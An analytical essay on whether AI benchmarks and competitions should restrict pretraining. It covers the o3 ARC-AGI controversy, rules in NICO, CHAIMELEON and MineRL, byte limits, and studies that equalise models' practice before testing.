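In December 2024, OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, solved about three-quarters of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, far more than any earlier language model. ARC Prize disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or 300 solved puzzles. OpenAI had given no further details, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

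One critic wrote online that training o3 on ARC's public training set was cheating, then withdrew the word because the set exists for people to train on. The critic still thought it misleading to compare o3 with language models that had not trained on ARC puzzles. ARC was supposed to test whether a system could work out an unfamiliar kind of task by itself, and o3's developers had already trained it on that kind of task. Others disagreed, saying that a few hundred puzzles mostly teach a model how to format its answers, since they don't reveal the rules of other puzzles. They added that people need practice too, and that nobody had complained about an earlier champion that trained only on ARC and did so during the test.

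People at OpenAI denied fine-tuning o3 for ARC. The critic suspected that the puzzles had gone into the model's general training instead. If so, the denial and ARC Prize's disclosure could both be true. Testing the same model trained without the 300 puzzles would have shown how much they affected its score.

Outsiders can rarely run such a test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most language models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with the benchmarks used to evaluate them, and that outsiders can't measure this without the training data. They want developers to report the overlap.

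Three hundred puzzles is also little training by the standards of ARC entrants. According to ARC Prize, the joint entry by Akyürek's team and the BARC team improved after training on 400,000 artificial puzzles, a thousand times the size of the public training set. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists its offline training recipe as a main contribution.

### NICO: starting from random weights

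The simplest remedy is to forbid earlier training altogether. The NICO challenge of 2022 tested whether a network that had learned to recognise objects in some surroundings could recognise them in others. Entrants had to start from random weights, so they couldn't use weights trained on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which developers usually trained image networks first.

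NICO-official (2022), in *NO external data (including ImageNet) can be used*, justified the ban by saying that outside information about contexts or categories could help a model learn about test data that should be "totally unseen". This is a better reason than fairness between entrants. If the contest is meant to measure whether a network trained on dogs on grass can recognise a dog in snow, it can't measure that with a network already trained on dogs in snow, even if every entrant uses the same network.

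When vtddggg (2022) asked in *If we can use model ensemble or test-time augmentation* what the NICO contest allowed, the organisers explained their ban on test-time fine-tuning. The contest measured generalisation rather than adaptation, so a program could not update the model during testing, though it could crop or flip a test image before classifying it. The network could therefore learn only from the official training images.

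Entrants could break the first rule by accident, because PyTorch, a standard programming library, loaded ImageNet weights by default. The organisers posted a warning the next day, with the line of code that prevents this.

The organisers could also catch deliberate violations. *SimpleDG* (2022), by the second-placed team on one public leaderboard, reports that in the second phase each team's model had to be trainable on a server with eight graphics processors, and that the organisers reproduced the method and tested it on private images. If an entrant had secretly used ImageNet weights, the reproduced score wouldn't have matched the claimed one. *Bag of Tricks for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), describes the winning entry for that track, which scored 88.16% on the public test and 75.65% on the private one. Harder private images could explain the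 drop, but so could months of choosing methods by their public scores, which a ban on pretraining doesn't prevent.

The main drawback of the ban is that it limits testing to networks hardly anyone would use. Someone who wants to recognise animals in photographs can download a pretrained network for free and will probably get better results with it.

### CHAIMELEON: models that anyone can download

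CHAIMELEON, a medical-imaging contest, started with a similar ban in 2023. Its rules excluded additional data and pretrained models "to ensure a fair comparison". agaldran (2023), in *Pretrained weights*, asked whether the ban covered weights publicly available online, such as those trained on ImageNet. agaldran wrote that these weights might improve the results and that it was hard to see how they would make the competition unfair.

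Ten days later the organisers changed the rule to allow open-source pretrained models, though entrants still couldn't add data of their own (alvaroparicio, 2023, *Update on usage of pre-trained models*). The new clause begins with the same words about a fair comparison, but these now meant that every entrant could get the same preparation, rather than that no entrant had any.

DrivenData set the same limit when tetelias asked, in *Using Pre-trained models*, about a contest that banned external data. DrivenData allowed computer-vision models that were freely available when the contest started. Without that cutoff date, an entrant could train a model for the contest, publish it shortly before the deadline and call it open.

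Under this compromise, oddly, an entrant may not add a single outside photograph but may use a network trained on a million of them. The compromise also works only if the public models haven't trained on the test items, which is a reasonable assumption for unpublished hospital scans but a poor one for a benchmark that has been online for years.

### MineRL: judging the training code

The organisers of MineRL, a contest on the platform AIcrowd, went further than NICO by judging the training itself. Entrants had to write a program that learned to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires first collecting wood, making tools and mining iron. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* that they wanted to evaluate "learning procedures rather than pre-trained agents".

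To keep pretrained models out, the organisers deleted large files from the submissions. In the 2019 contest, an entrant on the forum quoted the limit as 15 MB and asked about a pretrained model of only 1.5 MB. Another participant thought the limit was too loose, because their own models were well below 10 MB and removing most of the weights could make them much smaller. An organiser answered that even a small number of pretrained weights was forbidden. The organiser said the size limit was an easy way to enforce the rule generally, and that the organisers would also read the code.

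The final round limited file size to 4 MB, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020). At four bytes per weight, a 4 MB file can still hold a million weights, 13 times as many as CompressARC uses, so a size limit alone couldn't keep out pretrained weights.

The organisers enforced the remaining limits on earlier training mainly by retraining the finalists' systems. Each finalist could submit up to five training programs. The organisers ran each one from random weights for six days, with at most 8 million frames of the game, or about 110 hours of play. They also replaced the game's textures, so that everything looked different, and changed the effects of the player's actions.

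An entrant could have hidden a small network, already trained to recognise trees and chop them down, for the training program to load at the start. Retraining alone wouldn't have prevented this, but the hidden network would have been much less useful once the trees looked different and the same commands did different things. Entrants who obeyed the rule were not disadvantaged, because their programs learned the new textures during the six days of training. The size limit didn't restrict what a program learned during the organisers' run either. In *Evaluation result says file too large* (2019), an entrant worried about a saved model of over 30 MB and was told that models trained during that run could be far larger.

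The ranking changed greatly between the rounds. In the first round, in which entrants trained their own models, the team CDS came fifth with 29.62 points. It won the second with 61.61. None of the first round's top three teams appears in the second round's top nine. This doesn't show that they cheated, because some teams may have failed the code check between the rounds, and a legitimate training program may also do badly in an altered game.

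With 13 finalists, five programs each and six days per program, the organisers had committed themselves to as many as 390 days of computing. The rules fixed the hardware, so they couldn't use faster machines to shorten a run, and the results were late. Before that, a committee had spent more hours than expected checking first-round code for hand-written strategies. Checking the number of frames or hours was easier than either task.

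Later contests in the series relaxed the ban. The rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020* allowed public pretrained models that were not trained on Minecraft. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* also allowed models that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft.

### Limiting what an entry can contain

MineRL's size limit was a rough way to detect something the rules forbade. In Parameter Golf, the limit on the whole artifact was itself the rule, so a 1.5 MB model would have used up 1.5 MB of the limit. The organisers didn't have to decide whether numbers in a file were learned weights, hand-written settings or a table of common words.

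Counting the total size also prevents entrants from evading the limit by splitting their data into smaller files, as they could if the limit applied to each file. A later set of MineRL rules, quoted in *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference*, had to forbid entrants from doing this with datasets of more than 30 MB, and enforcement relied on people noticing violations.

However, a limit on bytes protects a test only if the test is large. Parameter Golf's validation text was more than nine times the size of the artifact. The answers to 400 ARC puzzles, at no more than about 375 bytes per grid, would fit into 150,000 bytes, so an artifact of Parameter Golf's size could hold them a hundred times over. ARC's answers are protected by hiding the puzzles, and a size limit could only restrict how much general preparation a program brings.

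The byte limit also doesn't measure how much work went into a submission, since a small network may come from a long search through designs and settings. Parameter Golf limited the final training run to ten minutes, but entrants could run as many experiments beforehand as they could pay for.

### Giving every model the same practice

None of these rules can be applied to a finished language model, because its pretraining is over and its developers won't repeat it for a contest. The Max Planck Institute proposes adding training instead of removing it, by training every model on the same task before testing so much that earlier differences should stop mattering.

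Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 were really better than older ones, or had just practised more on this type of question. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the formula

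$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\, \log C - c) + \delta N + r,$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computing used for its pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The constant $c$ marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing. The number of interest is $\delta$, the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing.

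They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again. As a check, they gave copies of older models extra training and compared the copies with the originals.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage, tested as they were | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models' advantage after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
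| Practised copies' advantage over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same copies' advantage after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are the strongest part of the argument. Extra practice created an advantage like the one newer models had, and equal practice removed it. In the first two rows, by contrast, the researchers didn't know what the newer models had trained on.

Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the newer models' advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles). Newer models had no significant advantage when the team scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to its text. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, as in MMLU, the newer models' advantage was about as large as on MMLU. If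 the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how equal practice affects rankings. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models, and measured how well the benchmarks agreed using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on 76% of model pairs, and 0.76 means that they agree on 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

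Higher agreement among benchmarks is more useful to someone choosing a model to fine-tune than to someone who will use a model as it is. After equal practice, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, so the 24 benchmarks were measuring much the same thing. A user who needs a model with an unusual strength might prefer the original disagreement. Zhang and colleagues (2025) had recommended making equal practice a default part of benchmarking, but the 2026 version presents it as a complement to ordinary testing.

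The method also needs access to a model's weights, which developers of the strongest commercial models don't provide. Zhang and colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The method needs suitable practice material too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the collection. AIME has no official training set, so the organisers' choice of practice material could decide who wins.

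Wang and Heckel's solution is to train every model on the test questions. They first train each model on one solved question so that it learns the format, and then apply TTRL's majority vote to the benchmark's unlabelled questions. This would be joint adaptation and an unfair advantage if only one entrant did it, but organisers can use it to equalise preparation by applying it to every model.

They also ran a check that Zuo and colleagues had not. They split MATH-500 at random, trained models on the questions in one half, and tested them on both halves. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the half the models had not trained on, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from getting used to the kind of question rather than from practising the particular ones. The check can't exclude contamination, because a model that memorised MATH-500 during pretraining would have memorised both halves.

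According to the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored on average 27 points higher than the base model. When Wang and Heckel gave all of them the same test-time training, the difference almost disappeared. They conclude that much of the reported progress in reasoning was familiarity with the task. Contamination could also explain some of the Qwen2.5-Math base model's gain, if the training improved its recall of memorised answers, though Llama models showed a similar pattern. Versions trained on the output of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead, so test-time training doesn't simply make all models equal.

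Giving o3's rivals equal practice would have meant training them on the same 300 puzzles and testing them all again. That would have answered the critic's complaint without forbidding anything, but only if the rivals' developers had cooperated.

### Should ARC ban pretraining?

Vakde's proposal for ARC would bring back a ban on earlier training. Every system would have to train from scratch after its submission, as Vakde's own model does, and could then learn freely from the hidden puzzles' demonstration pairs and test inputs. This is almost the reverse of DrivenData's policy, which lets entrants use a public pretrained model but forbids them to train it on the test data.

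Vakde's two main reasons for a ban, given in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, are that it would keep out artificial ARC puzzles and put all training inside the test's time limit. Vakde argues that if earlier training is unlimited, a developer can produce so much similar material that the test puzzles no longer count as new. Vakde accepts that artificial data made sense until 2024, while neural networks did badly on ARC, but says everyone now knows these networks can learn almost anything from enough examples.

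The second reason is stronger than the first. If a program is submitted without trained weights, the 12-hour limit covers all the training behind its answers, though not the experiments behind its design. But a program doesn't need trained weights to use artificial puzzles. It could include a short script that generates thousands of them, then train on them within the 12 hours. ARC Prize would have to forbid that separately, and then decide whether rotated and recoloured copies of real puzzles, which Vakde's model uses, count as artificial.

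Kaggle runs the entries itself, so a ban would be easier to enforce there than in most contests. The organisers would still face MineRL's problem of small files, and would need to set a size limit, check the code, or do both.

The obvious drawback of banning earlier training is that it would exclude many systems. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde writes that every earlier attempt except CompressARC had trained offline before the test. HRM is arguably another exception, since it can train on everything in a single run, but the claim is broadly right. The ban would exclude all commercial language models and at least the top two contest winners that ARC Prize lists for 2025, NVARC and the ARChitects. TRM could enter in principle, but its normal training takes far longer than the contest allows. On ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's from-scratch model scores more than 80 points below the winner of the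 2026 contest.

Vakde would count that gap in the proposal's favour. Even if systems with unlimited preparation have nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzles could still test how much a system can learn from a few examples. This is a good argument for a new contest on the old puzzles, but a weaker one for changing the rules of the existing contest, because ARC was also meant to measure how well a system applies general skills it learned beforehand to a new puzzle.

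A ban wouldn't make the comparison with people fairer either. Some readers of Vakde's post doubted that a baby could solve these puzzles, and others pointed out that people learn quickly from one or two examples because they have a lifetime of experience and, before that, evolution. Solving ARC's puzzles requires the knowledge of a four-year-old, and a network that starts from random weights has to learn it from about a thousand puzzles. Some pretraining would therefore make the comparison fairer, though nobody knows how much text or video would match a child's first four years. A ban would be useful for comparing learning methods with one another, since every network would start with no experience.

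A ban on pretraining would not stop designers from building their own assumptions into a model. The three-coordinate positions in Vakde's model, which account for 20 points of its score on ARC-AGI-1, came from its designer and not from training. The ban would also admit the brute-force search program from the 2024 contest, although a person chose its simple operations with ARC in mind. Vakde agrees that building in such assumptions is bad.

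MineRL shows how hard it is to keep designers' knowledge out of their entries. In the 2019 contest, entrants put a lot of effort into simplifying the player's actions by hand. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers disguised the actions and the contents of the player's inventory for 2020. A randomly generated code turned each of them into a list of 64 numbers, so entrants couldn't tell which numbers meant "jump" or "three planks". The organisers changed the code again before the final round.

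This stopped entrants from redesigning the actions by hand. Most of the leading teams instead had a program sort the recorded actions of human players into groups, a method that would also work for other games. The average score of the nine best teams in the final round fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42, although Guss and colleagues also mention the pandemic and fewer submissions. Entrants still knew that the game was Minecraft. Several divided the task into stages, each with its own network, and Guss and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the game influenced such choices. They suggest also training the entries on a different game, which entrants couldn't have planned for.

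ARC could disguise its puzzles by shuffling the cells of every grid in the same secret way, so that designers couldn't build knowledge of which cells are neighbours into their systems. But people couldn't solve the shuffled puzzles either, and the benchmark would lose the human scores that make its results meaningful.

A separate ranking would avoid most of these problems. MineRL had one track for programs that could practise in the game and another for programs that could learn only from recordings of people playing it. Vakde also asks ARC Prize to show systems with large amounts of earlier training separately, instead of plotting all systems on one chart. Systems that train from scratch could then compete on how much they learn from a thousand puzzles, and nobody would have to disqualify the rest.
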